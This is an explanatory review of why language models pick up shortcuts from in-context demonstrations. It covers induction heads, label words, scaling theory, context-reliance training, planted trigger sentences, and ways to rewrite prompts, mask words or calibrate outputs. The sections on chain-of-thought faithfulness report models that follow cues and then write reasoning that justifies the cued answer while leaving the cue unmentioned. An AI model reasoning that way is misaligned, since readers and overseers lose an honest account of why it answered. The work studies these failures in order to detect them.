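$$A_i = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

The head computes $\mathbf{q}$ from the current position and $\mathbf{k}_i$ from position $i$, each with $d$ numbers. The better they match, the larger the share $A_i$ that position $i$ gets. Training determines what counts as a match, which could be the same word, the same sentiment or the same odd sentence at the end of a review.

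### Heads that repeat what came next

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of heads that copy from earlier text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read another "Mrs":

1. A head in an early layer has already copied information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector for "Dursley" therefore records that "Mrs" came before it.
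2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, matches the new "Mrs" against these records and attends to "Dursley".
3. The induction head raises the logit of "Dursley" as the next token.

This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, but it can also mislead. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before the text mentions "Mrs Potter". Models got worse at predicting "Potter" once they had developed induction heads, because they predicted "Dursley" again. This is a small, natural example of a shortcut, since the pattern fits the first two cases but not the third.

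Some induction heads match by category instead of exact words. Olsson and colleagues made up lines such as "June lion: 0" and "gray pineapple: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. In a model with 13 billion weights, one such head directed about 65% of its attention to the right positions in earlier lines of the same category. A model has to do something similar with labelled reviews.

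In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, just as the models became much better at using context. Before then, the models gave the 500th token of a text less than 1.2 times the probability they gave the 50th, comparing geometric averages. Afterwards the ratio was about 1.5, and it was roughly the same for models of very different sizes. If copying by induction heads explained all shortcuts, there would be little reason to expect larger models to be more susceptible.

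Induction heads probably don't explain all of these shortcuts. Olsson and colleagues found that removing them destroyed nearly all in-context learning in small attention-only models, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. They also measured in-context learning by how much easier later tokens are to predict than earlier ones, which isn't the same as accuracy on a few-shot task.

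Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured few-shot accuracy directly, using prompts with ten demonstrations and 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, provided that function-vector heads, whose output represents the task, stayed in place. Researchers identify these heads by averaging a head's output over many prompts for a task, inserting the average into a prompt with shuffled answers, and checking whether the right answer becomes more likely. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference in effect between the two types grew with model size. Some function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

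Literal copying seems to matter more when the tokens are meaningless. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on artificial token sequences, removing induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance and severely impaired a model with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A planted string such as "pbx" is an intermediate case because it is a meaningless token in an otherwise meaningful task.

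### Label words as collecting points

Another part of the explanation concerns the label words. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). They propose that information from each demonstration collects at its label word in the early layers, and that in the later layers the model draws on the label words at the final position of the prompt, where it has to answer.

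To test the early stage, the researchers prevented the label words from attending to the text before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' predictions considerably, but doing it in the last five made little difference. Isolating random words instead of the label words also made little difference.

The evidence for the later stage is a correlation. In the deep layers, the attention from the final position to each label word predicted the model's answer with a score of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues also kept the processed label words and discarded the rest of the examples, which made the model 1.8 times as fast and reduced its performance only slightly. So the label words must hold much of what the model needs from the examples.

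This process doesn't limit the label words to gathering information about the intended feature. If the label "negative" gathers information from a review that ends with "This is a shortcut.", it could pick up that sentence along with the sentiment.

### Following a trigger through the model

These findings suggest how a model could come to call a clever thriller "negative" because the review ends with the planted sentence:

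| Step | What would happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Negative" gathers the planted sentence from its demonstrations | Label words do gather information from demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues didn't test a trigger |
| 2 | The position after the thriller review gathers both the praise and the sentence | Attention makes this possible, but how much of each it gathers is unknown |
| 3 | The shared sentence draws attention to "negative" | Attention to a label word goes with the answer, but that the trigger causes the match is conjecture |
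| 4 | "Negative" becomes the more likely answer | Tang and colleagues observed the change in answers, without tracing it inside the model |

The attention formula shows that the trigger wouldn't have to erase the sentiment to change the answer. For one "positive" and one "negative" in the prompt, the ratio of their attention is

$$\frac{A_{\text{neg}}}{A_{\text{pos}}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot(\mathbf{k}_{\text{neg}}-\mathbf{k}_{\text{pos}})}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

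Suppose the praise alone puts "positive" ahead by 2 in the exponent, which gives it about 7.4 times as much attention as "negative". If the planted sentence adds 3 to the score of "negative", then "negative" gets about 2.7 times as much as "positive". (The numbers are made up, and a real model combines many heads.)

This account explains why the trigger had to be in both the demonstrations and the test review to do much damage. It also fits the finding that a trigger just before the label did the most harm, since the first head in the copying circuit passes information to the next token. It doesn't explain why one triggered demonstration did more harm than four.

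A trigger could also work through function-vector heads, by changing the model's representation of the task from "judge the sentiment" to something like "look for that sentence". Yang and colleagues saw this kind of change, though without a planted trigger, when an ambiguous pair in a list of products and makers strengthened the components for countries.

The closest causal evidence comes from Jiao and colleagues, who tested whether models could infer a rule from demonstrations, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for. When they changed one demonstration to follow a different rule, accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight demonstrations were correct. On the arithmetic task, when the change made Qwen3 with 4 billion weights switch from a right answer to a wrong one, the model had used the odd demonstration's operation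 81% of the time, so most of these mistakes weren't random.

They traced the problem to two groups of heads. Some heads in the early and middle layers attended too much to particular positions in the prompt, regardless of what the example there contained. Some late heads reduced their support for the correct rule when the wrong one was present. Switching off a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%, so they contribute to the errors. Here too, the misleading evidence was a wrong answer in a demonstration, whereas a planted trigger leaves every answer correct.

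### A theory of why larger models might be more easily distracted

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation for why size might matter, which they prove for very simplified transformers.

In Shi and colleagues' main example, each input is a list of $d$ numbers, or features, and the answer is a weighted sum of them. The weights change from task to task, so the model has to work them out from the demonstrations. Some features vary a lot between inputs and others vary little. The researchers treat the first kind as useful, like the words "positive" and "negative" in real text, and the second kind as unimportant, like "even" and "just".

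The model is a single attention head without the exponential in the formula above. Its size is the rank $r$ of its attention matrix, which limits how many features it can use. They prove that the best model of size $r$ uses the $r$ features that vary most and ignores the others. If the training prompts were long, its prediction for a query is roughly

$$\hat{y} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{1}{\lambda_j}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,x_{ij}\right) x_{qj}$$

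Here $M$ is the number of demonstrations, $x_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of demonstration $i$, $y_i$ is that demonstration's answer, $x_{qj}$ is feature $j$ of the query, and $\lambda_j$ is the feature's variance. The part in brackets measures how closely feature $j$ goes with the answers in the demonstrations. The model multiplies this measure by the query's value for that feature and adds up the results.

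With only a few demonstrations, an irrelevant feature will go with the answers to some extent by chance. A larger model uses more features, so it adds more of these accidental correlations to its prediction. If the smaller model already covers everything the task needs, then increasing the size from $r$ to $r'$ raises the expected squared error by about

$$\frac{r'-r}{M}\,\big(S+\sigma^2\big)$$

where $S$ is the variance of the correct answers and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of random errors in the demonstrations' answers. With 16 demonstrations, sizes of 2 and 6, and $S = \sigma^2 = 1$, the larger model's error is higher by 4/16 × 2 = 0.5. With 64 demonstrations, the difference shrinks to 0.125. The larger model can still be better if the task depends on a feature that the smaller one ignores, because no number of demonstrations can correct for the missing feature.

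The second example is a nonlinear task whose label depends on whether two hidden features have the same sign. Model size here means the number of attention heads. If two of eight features are important, a model with four heads can handle the important ones, and a model with eight heads can handle all of them. Both pick up the useful signal equally well, but the smaller model takes in half as much noise, measured by the noise's expected squared magnitude. The proof assumes that tasks involving the other six features are rare in training.

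In both examples, the larger model is less robust than the smaller one only if it learned irrelevant features in training and the prompt also contains noise. If either condition is missing, the two models are equally robust.

### How far the theory applies to real models

Shi and colleagues tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion weights on five classification tasks, reversing the labels of a growing share of the 16 demonstrations. The larger models' accuracy fell more. The smaller models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and rarely dropped below chance, which agrees with Jerry Wei and colleagues' results.

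But reversing every label doesn't test the theory. In the weighted-sum example, it changes the sign of every weight, and the resulting task is as common in training as the original, so a model of any size would learn it equally well. In the nonlinear example, the formula gives the same predictions at both sizes when all the labels change sign. So neither version explains why small Llama models resist fully reversed labels. They probably do so because they rely on what "positive" and "negative" mean, and the theory doesn't account for the meaning of labels. Reversing a quarter of the labels would be closer to the random noise that the theory describes.

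In another experiment, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and measured how strongly attention in the final layer connected the labels to each sentence. Llama 2 with 13 billion weights focused mainly on the review, whereas the 70-billion version attended to both sentences. This result matches the theory's prediction better than the experiment with reversed labels does, but it covers only two models, and attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence affected the answer.

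A planted trigger also differs from the noise in the theory because it stays correlated with the label however many demonstrations there are. Shi and colleagues don't extend the prediction formula to this case, but it can be extended. If only the larger model covers the trigger feature, then only that model will follow it, and if both models cover it, they will follow it about equally. On this reading, susceptibility should rise with size only for cues that small models don't cover.

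That would help explain some results, such as Kukreja and colleagues' finding that larger models give a bigger boost to a random word from the prompt. It doesn't explain why the same models gave a smaller boost to a false answer. In the theory, a larger model only gains extra features, whereas real large models are usually better at the intended task too.

### Neurons that favour the false answer

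Li and colleagues looked for the parts of a model through which the demonstrations in FakeContext-Bench lead it to a false answer. They compared the internal activity of the Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights on each prompt with and without the demonstrations. They searched the feed-forward networks in the last 12 of the model's 36 layers for neurons that were more active with the demonstrations and whose output favoured the false theory's answer.

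They chose the neurons using 486 of the theories and tested them on 209 others. For the test, they ran the full prompt but set the chosen neurons to the values they had without the demonstrations. If these neurons carry the misleading influence, the real answer should gain ground. The table shows the change in its logit relative to the false answer's, measured at the first token where the two answers differ:

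| Neurons replaced | Gain for the real answer | Range for random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.024 | −0.005 to +0.006 |
| 20 | +0.047 | +0.001 to +0.012 |
| 50 | +0.069 | −0.020 to +0.011 |

The gain grows with the number of neurons and exceeds that of every random set, but it is tiny. A gain of 0.069 multiplies the odds of the real answer by about 1.07, which would raise its share from 50% to 51.7% if the two tokens were equally likely to begin with. One of the three gains, with a standard error of 0.035, is less than two standard errors from zero.

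Removing the demonstrations raised the Reality Rate of the Qwen3 base models by almost 30 points on average, so these 50 neurons can account for very little of the effect. Even the highest-ranked neuron changed its activity in the same direction in only 60% of the theories used to choose it. Li and colleagues say only that part of the influence seems to be concentrated in late layers. The rest may be spread over many more neurons, or run through attention heads and earlier layers that they didn't test.

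### Training that rewards relying on context

A model may also follow its prompt because doing so worked well in training. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each training question came with eight short documents. In one version of the training data, all eight were relevant and supported the correct answer, while in another they all came from a different subject. The researchers then tested the models with helpful documents, misleading documents or none.

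The table shows how the results changed, in percentage points, when the training documents were relevant instead of irrelevant:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy without documents | Gap between helpful and misleading documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −5.4 | +42.8 |
| 1.7 billion | −3.6 | +25.6 |
| 4 billion | −5.3 | +23.3 |
| 8 billion | −1.7 | +23.6 |
| 14 billion | −6.3 | +18.0 |

Models trained with relevant documents did better when the test documents were helpful and worse when they were misleading, which widened the gap between the two cases. The gap grew much less for the largest model than for the smallest. The wider gap is unsurprising, since the relevant documents in training always pointed to the right answer. The models learned a shortcut, "trust the documents", which makes them more vulnerable to whatever their prompts contain.

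Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained two versions of three of the models with relevant documents, updating only the attention weights in one version and only the feed-forward weights in the other. The attention-only versions scored 5.9 to 12.0 points lower than the feed-forward-only versions when given misleading documents, and 2.2 to 9.0 points higher when given helpful ones. Much of the added reliance on context therefore seems to develop in the attention weights.

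These tests used documents, but the researchers also trained tiny models, with at most 7.5 million weights, on prompts containing demonstrations. At test time, the demonstrations followed either the correct rule or a consistent wrong one. On bit-string and letter-string tasks, the gap in performance between the two cases grew as the training prompts included more demonstrations. It didn't change on single-digit arithmetic, and on a simple cipher it changed only with the longest prompts. The researchers suggest that a model comes to depend on demonstrations when using them is easier than storing the rule in its weights. They point to smaller training updates on the tasks where dependence grew, which are a fairly indirect sign of an easier solution.

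They also trained models with 20 to 750 million weights from scratch on the same amount of text from books, but with different context lengths. Accuracy on questions without supporting documents peaked at a context length of about 2,048 tokens and then fell. This fits the idea that a model stores less in its weights when more of the relevant information is in the context, but it doesn't show that models trained on long contexts pick up more shortcuts from demonstrations.

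### Whether the transformer design is to blame

Small changes in design can affect how easily a model learns to copy. A standard transformer with one layer can't form an induction head, because the circuit needs two heads in different layers. Olsson and colleagues altered the attention formula so that the vector for each position also included part of the vector for the position before it:

$$\mathbf{k}'_j = \beta\,\mathbf{k}_j + (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{k}_{j-1}$$

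The model learned a separate mixing weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for each head. This mixing performs the function of the first head in the circuit. With the change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they had previously lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that in a simplified two-layer transformer, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. Design and training conditions therefore both influence when copying appears, though neither study tested shortcuts.

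State-space models differ more, because they read the prompt from left to right and keep a running summary of fixed size instead of attending to every earlier token. That might make it harder to copy an exact string from far back, but a sentence that appears in several demonstrations could easily remain in the summary. The closest evidence comes from *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, which found that small models can partly learn flipped labels. But learning a new meaning for the labels is a different ability from ignoring a stray cue, and none of the studies described here compares a transformer with a state-space model on planted cues.

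The transformer design still may not be the only cause, because ambiguous demonstrations are a problem for any design. Geirhos and colleagues' star-and-moon network learned its shortcut without any demonstrations to attend to.

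## Does reasoning before answering help?

A model that has to answer with its next token has little chance to check whether a pattern in the demonstrations applies. If it writes out a chain of thought first, it could work through the question and find that the pattern gives the wrong answer. But it could also use the chain of thought to produce a justification for the answer the pattern gives.

Written reasoning could help by making a model follow misleading cues less often. It could also help when the model does follow a cue, if the reasoning mentions the cue and so lets a reader discount the answer. Either benefit can occur without the other.

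### Counting switches and mentions

To measure how often a model follows a cue, one takes the questions on which it chooses some other option when the cue is absent, and counts how often it switches to the cued option when the cue is present. The mention rate covers only the switched answers:

$$\text{following rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the cued option}}{\text{questions with another answer when the cue is absent}}$$

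$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\text{switches whose reasoning gives the cue as a reason}}{\text{switches to the cued option}}$$

Here is a worked count for two imaginary models:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with another answer when the cue is absent | 800 | 800 |
| Switches to the cued option | 120 | 16 |
| Following rate | 15% | 2% |
| Switches that mention the cue | 30 | 2 |
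| Mention rate | 25% | 12.5% |
| Silent switches | 90 | 14 |

P has twice the mention rate of Q, but it also has more than six times as many silent switches, which a reader of the reasoning would miss. The following rate alone doesn't determine the number of silent switches either, because a third model could switch 120 times, like P, but mention the cue every time. Silent switches make up a share $f(1-m)$ of the questions, where $f$ is the following rate and $m$ is the mention rate. For P, this share is 11.25%.

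*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) instead counts every answer that agrees with a preference stated in the prompt, including answers the model would have given anyway. It reports that, across 15 models, between 43% and 58% of answers agreed, depending on how the prompt conveyed the preference. On a question with two sides, a model that ignored the preference could still agree with it half the time.

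### Reasoning that argues for the pattern

The models answered without reasoning in Han and colleagues' same-letter prompts, where every demonstration had the answer A. Turpin and colleagues had tested a similar prompt with chain of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They reordered the options in questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, so that A was correct in every demonstration. According to Chua and colleagues, the models then wrote reasoning that justified answering A to a new question, without mentioning the pattern. This is arguably worse than a wrong letter alone, because the reader also gets an argument for the wrong answer.

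Chua and colleagues measured the effect of other cues on GPT-3.5, again with written reasoning. In the black-square test, the model chose the marked wrong option 52 percentage points more often than without the cue. On Hindsight Neglect, the task about judging bets, the difference was 34 points.

The Hindsight Neglect figure may be too high. The comparison prompts had demonstrations in which the right answer didn't match the outcome of the bet. The query has the same mismatch, so those demonstrations may have pushed the model towards the correct answer instead of being neutral.

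In another experiment, one of the demonstrations was the test question itself with a wrong answer, and the model then had to answer the same question. GPT-3.5 gave that wrong answer 36 percentage points more often than it otherwise would. The prompt warned that some labels might be wrong, so repeating the answer wasn't a reasonable guess about what the user wanted. However, this experiment tests whether a model copies one particular answer, not whether it learns a rule from several examples.

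The researchers read 1,040 responses in which a model had given the answer that a cue favoured. When the cue was squares, wrong labels or lucky bets, none of the responses mentioned it. Checking the logic wouldn't have caught all of these errors, since 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses on MMLU gave logically valid reasoning for the wrong answer that the cue favoured.

### Reasoning models on the same cues

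Chua and Evans repeated the black-square and wrong-label tests on three reasoning models, comparing each with an ordinary chat model from the same developer that also reasoned step by step. The ordinary model is first in each pair below. "Silent" is the share of questions with a switch that the reasoning didn't mention, calculated from the other two rates. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Square: followed | Mentioned | Silent | Wrong label: followed | Mentioned | Silent |
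|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 20.2 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12.9 | 25.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 25.4 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.1 | 0.6 | 15.0 | 20.2 | 1.7 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21.6 | 35.0 | 14.0 | 21.8 | 48.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 13.9 | 0.6 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 15.8 | 17.1 | 13.1 | 15.4 | 13.6 | 13.3 |

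Training a model to reason didn't reliably make it follow these cues less. DeepSeek's R1 followed both cues less often than V3, and this is the cleanest comparison because the two share a base model. QwQ followed the wrong label twice as often as the ordinary Qwen model, but it is also smaller, so the training may not be the cause.

Mention rates rose from almost zero to between 14% and 49%. Chua and Evans rightly present this as a large improvement, but it reduced silent switches less than one might expect. With the square, the reasoning version of Gemini mentioned the cue far more often than the ordinary version but also followed it more often, so silent switches fell only from 15.0% to 14.0% of the questions. Qwen's silent switches hardly changed with the square and increased with the wrong label.

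These results don't show how the same models would do without any reasoning. Shortcut Suite compared models with and without reasoning on its own cues, and reasoning helped some of the models and hurt others. The single-letter results of Gupta and colleagues can't be used for this comparison, because their models were much smaller and they selected the questions differently.

A response can mention a cue that didn't change the model's answer. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o to judge the responses, and it was supposed to count a mention only if the response described the cue as changing the answer. They then checked what share of the responses with such a mention were switches. With the square, the share was between 68% and 88% for the three reasoning models. With the wrong label, it was 84% for Gemini but only 49% for QwQ and 37% for R1, so R1 had not switched in most of the responses counted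 as mentioning the label.

### Why some cues go unmentioned

Reasoning models' longer responses can't fully explain why they mention more cues. In the black-square test, R1 mentioned the square more often than QwQ, even though its typical response was about 2,600 characters long and QwQ's was about 4,200. Telling the ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning also didn't make them mention cues much more often.

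Chua and Evans suspect that the usual training of chat models is partly responsible. Developers often use a reward model that scores whole responses by how much people would like them, and an admission such as "I chose C because of the square" may score badly. R1's training instead mostly rewarded correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning.

To test this idea, they collected pairs of responses in which a reasoning model gave the same answer to the same question, but only one response mentioned the cue. GPT-4o, standing in for a reward model, usually scored the one that didn't mention it higher. The evidence is indirect, because nobody outside the companies knows how their actual reward models would score these pairs.

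Later tests of reasoning models have found higher mention rates, but these tests put the cues in the question instead of the demonstrations. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models six kinds of hint, such as a suggested answer or information in the question's metadata. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the prompts with hints. Mention rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size.

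These rates are hard to compare with Chua and Evans's because the results depend heavily on what counts as a mention. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rate also depends on which text is examined. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning, compared with 28.6% of the answers written for the user.

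### Biased examples for models that see images

The clearest test of whether reasoning models learn to follow a cue from demonstrations uses images. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) showed models pictures of rooms and asked which of two objects was closer to the camera. The cues included a hint in the text, asterisks around an option, the order of the options, and a thicker box drawn around one object.

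The study ran each test with no demonstrations, with 25 ordinary demonstrations, and with 25 demonstrations in which the cue always pointed to the right answer. It then measured the accuracy gap, which is accuracy when the cue agrees with the correct answer minus accuracy when it conflicts. A wider gap means the model relies more on the cue.

Only the reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, measurably picked up the cue from the biased demonstrations. The gap widened significantly for these models, which included o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5. It did not widen significantly for the instruction-tuned models or for those that had learned to reason by imitating written examples.

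They still weren't the most easily misled overall, because their gaps were generally smaller than those of the other models, many of which already followed the cues without any demonstrations. When the cue was in the text, the researchers also left the pictures out of the demonstrations to strengthen its influence. Without a picture, only the cue in the example explains the answer that the pillow is closer than the desk, so a model that is good at learning from examples should pick it up.

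The reasoning models mentioned a pattern about as often after 25 demonstrations of it as they did after ordinary demonstrations or none. They mentioned hints in the text fairly often but rarely mentioned subtle visual cues, such as the thickness of a box. The other models almost never mentioned either.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also repeated Turpin's test on text-only models, including QwQ and several models trained on R1's reasoning. Putting the correct option first in every demonstration had a moderate effect, and reasoning models were about as susceptible as the others. Both kinds rarely mentioned the pattern. When an asterisk marked the correct option instead, the reasoning models mentioned the cue somewhat more often than the others.

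The researchers suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. An asterisk might be the user's way of marking the answer, but it would be odd to write "I chose this because it came first". This explanation fits the results, but they haven't tested it directly. If it is right, reading a model's reasoning is least useful for detecting cues that nobody would think to look for.

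In some responses, the model reasoned toward the right answer and then abruptly gave the other one. These contradictions were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so they could serve as a warning sign even when the model never mentions the cue. They were less common with visual cues.

### When the reasoning gets longer

A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice a shortcut, but also to adopt one. Gema and colleagues found signs of the second effect when they asked models to predict students' grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. When the prompt had no examples, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study time if it answered immediately. As its reasoning got longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Some other models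 also got worse, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved.

Adding demonstrations largely fixed this. With 8 or 16 real students and their grades in the prompt, every model made smaller errors, and for nearly all of them the length of the reasoning no longer mattered much. Claude Opus 4 still relied on study time even with long reasoning.

In their reasoning, the models looked for the students in the prompt who were most similar to the new one and used their grades as a guide, which suggests how the demonstrations helped. This works when the examples are a random sample of real students, as they were here. But if all the students with high grades in the prompt also happened to sleep eight hours, the same method could lead a model to judge new students by their sleep. A planted trigger could also exploit this method. Gema and colleagues' result therefore shows that good examples can correct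 a false assumption, but not that longer reasoning protects against bad examples.

More reasoning went with less pattern-following in a related test from August 2026. Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Pattern over Pixels*, gave models a screenshot of a web page and its code, with one value missing. The page had a row or stack of similar elements, and the code listed the others at 100% of the normal size. In the screenshot, the remaining element was visibly larger or smaller, at 80%, 90%, 110% or 120%. The model had to fill in its size:

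```
Card 1   width: 100%
Card 2   width: 100%
Card 3   width: __     (20% wider in the screenshot)
Card 4   width: 100%
```

The other cards have much the same effect as a set of examples that all share one answer, though they aren't strictly demonstrations. A model that completes the pattern answers 100%, which is always wrong.

ChatGPT-5.3 answered 806 of the 1,440 items without any reasoning, and gave 100% as its answer to 93.2% of them. The share of 100% answers fell to 40.8% when the model used around 64 tokens of reasoning, and was almost the same, 39.7%, with around 149 tokens. For Codex-5.3, a model specialised for programming, the share fell from 78.1% with the least reasoning to roughly 40% with more.

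A model that avoids the pattern can still answer incorrectly. With moderate reasoning, ChatGPT-5.3 was correct only 21.3% of the time, and another 37.9% of its answers matched neither the pattern nor the screenshot. Most of the answers that stopped following the pattern were therefore wrong in other ways. Codex-5.3 did better, and its accuracy rose from 20.8% to between 44% and 47.5%.

It's also unclear whether the reasoning caused the improvement. The amount of reasoning was left to the models, and they may have reasoned more about items where the odd element was easier to see. In that case, the visible difference could explain both the longer reasoning and the better answers. Gema and colleagues addressed this problem by telling the models how much to reason in some tests and comparing shorter and longer responses to the same question in others. A similar test with the screenshots would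 show how much of the fall from 93.2% is due to the reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues then examined 237 wrong answers of 100% for which other models had written an explanation:

| What the explanation did | Share |
|---|---|
| Relied on the code and ignored the screenshot | 26.2% |
| Described the element as the same size as the others | 59.1% |
| Noted that it looked different, but still answered 100% | 14.8% |

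In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated the width of a card at about 118%, which rounds to the correct answer of 120%, but then chose 100% as more consistent with the other cards. The reasoning version of Gemini similarly worked out the right option and then chose the one with the square. More reasoning wouldn't necessarily help in such cases, because the model had already reached the right answer before switching to another.

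How common this is remains uncertain, because only around 6% of the pattern-following answers came with an explanation. That share is based on about 3,800 such answers from the three models in this analysis, a total estimated from the paper's bias rates. The models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 noted the difference and overrode it in 45.5% of its explanations, but it gave only 22.

A model can also write a chain of thought that has little influence on its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examines this in a small reasoning model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights, using prompts that suggested an answer. Of 100 questions, the model already agreed with the suggestion on 37, switched to it on 58 and resisted it on five. The share of responses with at least one reasoning step that had a real effect on the answer fell from 58% without the suggestion to 15% with it. In the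 five cases where the model resisted, its reasoning seemed to matter about as much as it did without the suggestion, though five cases are far too few to establish a pattern.

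## Ways to reduce reliance on shortcuts

The easiest way to reduce reliance on a shortcut is to change the prompt, but that requires knowing what the cue is. Correcting the model's output probabilities doesn't require knowing the cue, but it only removes biases that shift the answers to every query in the same direction. Further training can address more kinds of cue, but it takes more work and has side effects.

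### Rewriting the demonstrations

If a cue goes with one label, the obvious fix is to make it go with both. Here is the earlier prompt with the planted sentence redistributed:

```
Review: The plot never gets going. This is a shortcut.
Sentiment: negative
Review: A warm and funny family film. This is a shortcut.
Sentiment: positive
Review: The lead actor is a delight.
Sentiment: positive
Review: Two hours I will never get back.
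Sentiment: negative
```

The sentence no longer helps predict the label, while sentiment still matches the label in all four demonstrations. The same approach works for length, topic, layout or any other cue the prompt writer can name. Using equal numbers of each label also removes the majority label, although one label still has to come last.

A balanced prompt weakens a model's preference but may not remove it. In Si and colleagues' experiments, counterexamples moved GPT-3 only part of the way towards the standard task. Another option is to ask for written reasoning, which helps some models and hurts others.

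The bigger problem is the number of possible cues. With two labels and $f$ yes-or-no cues, it takes $2^{f+1}$ demonstrations to include every combination of cues and label, which is 16 for three cues and 64 for five. Balancing each cue separately takes fewer demonstrations, but a combination such as "long and about a film" may still predict the label. Prompt writers therefore have to choose which cues to balance.

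### Finding a cue by masking words

Tang and colleagues suggest a way to find cues that nobody has thought of. They adapted LIME, a general method for explaining a model's predictions, to mask the words of a prompt one at a time and measure how the model's performance changes. One can write the importance of a word $w$ as

$$I(w) = p(\text{correct} \mid \text{prompt}) - p(\text{correct} \mid \text{prompt with } w \text{ masked})$$

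Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.30 for the review that calls a thriller clever and ends with a planted word. If masking "clever" lowers the probability to 0.22, that word has an importance of +0.08. If masking the planted word raises it to 0.65, that word has an importance of −0.35, which suggests it is misleading the model. Tang and colleagues compared the trigger words' scores with those of the most important other words on the SST2 counter-test set, and the trigger words stood out.

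Masking words to find a shortcut's trigger works best when one already has a test item on which the trigger points to the wrong answer. When the trigger points to the right answer, masking it lowers the probability of that answer, so it looks like a useful word. A person has to judge whether it should matter.

The method also looks for single words, so it will probably miss a cue such as length or Shakespearean style. It could miss a repeated cue too, because masking one copy leaves the others in place. Masking all the copies together would help. Tang and colleagues present masking only as a way to detect shortcuts and say they have no efficient method for reducing them.

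### Correcting the label probabilities

Calibration leaves the prompt alone and adjusts the probabilities that come out of the model. Zhao and colleagues measured GPT-3's lean by putting "N/A" in place of the query. Their method, contextual calibration, then corrects the probabilities for real queries:

$$\hat{\mathbf{q}} = \text{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\hat{\mathbf{p}} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \mathbf{W} = \text{diag}(\hat{\mathbf{p}}_{\text{cf}})^{-1}, \qquad \mathbf{b} = \mathbf{0}$$

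Here $\hat{\mathbf{p}}$ contains the label probabilities for the real query, scaled to add up to 1, and $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_{\text{cf}}$ contains those for the content-free input. The softmax turns the results back into probabilities without changing which is largest. So the method divides each label's probability by its content-free probability and picks the label with the highest result.

With one negative and one positive demonstration, "N/A" got 61.8% for "Positive" and therefore 38.2% for "Negative". Suppose a real review gets 58% and 42%:

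| Label | Real review | "N/A" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.58 | 0.618 | 0.94 |
| Negative | 0.42 | 0.382 | 1.10 |

Calibration changes the answer from "Positive" to "Negative". With two labels, the method amounts to moving the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to the content-free input's score, here 61.8%.

In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a masked word. Here are some of the results, as accuracy in per cent:

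| GPT-3 model and dataset | Demonstrations | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion, DBPedia (topics) | 1 | 25.9 | 61.6 |
| 2.7 billion, SST-2 (film reviews) | 8 | 54.0 | 82.0 |
| 175 billion, AG News (topics) | 4 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| 175 billion, SST-2 | 8 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
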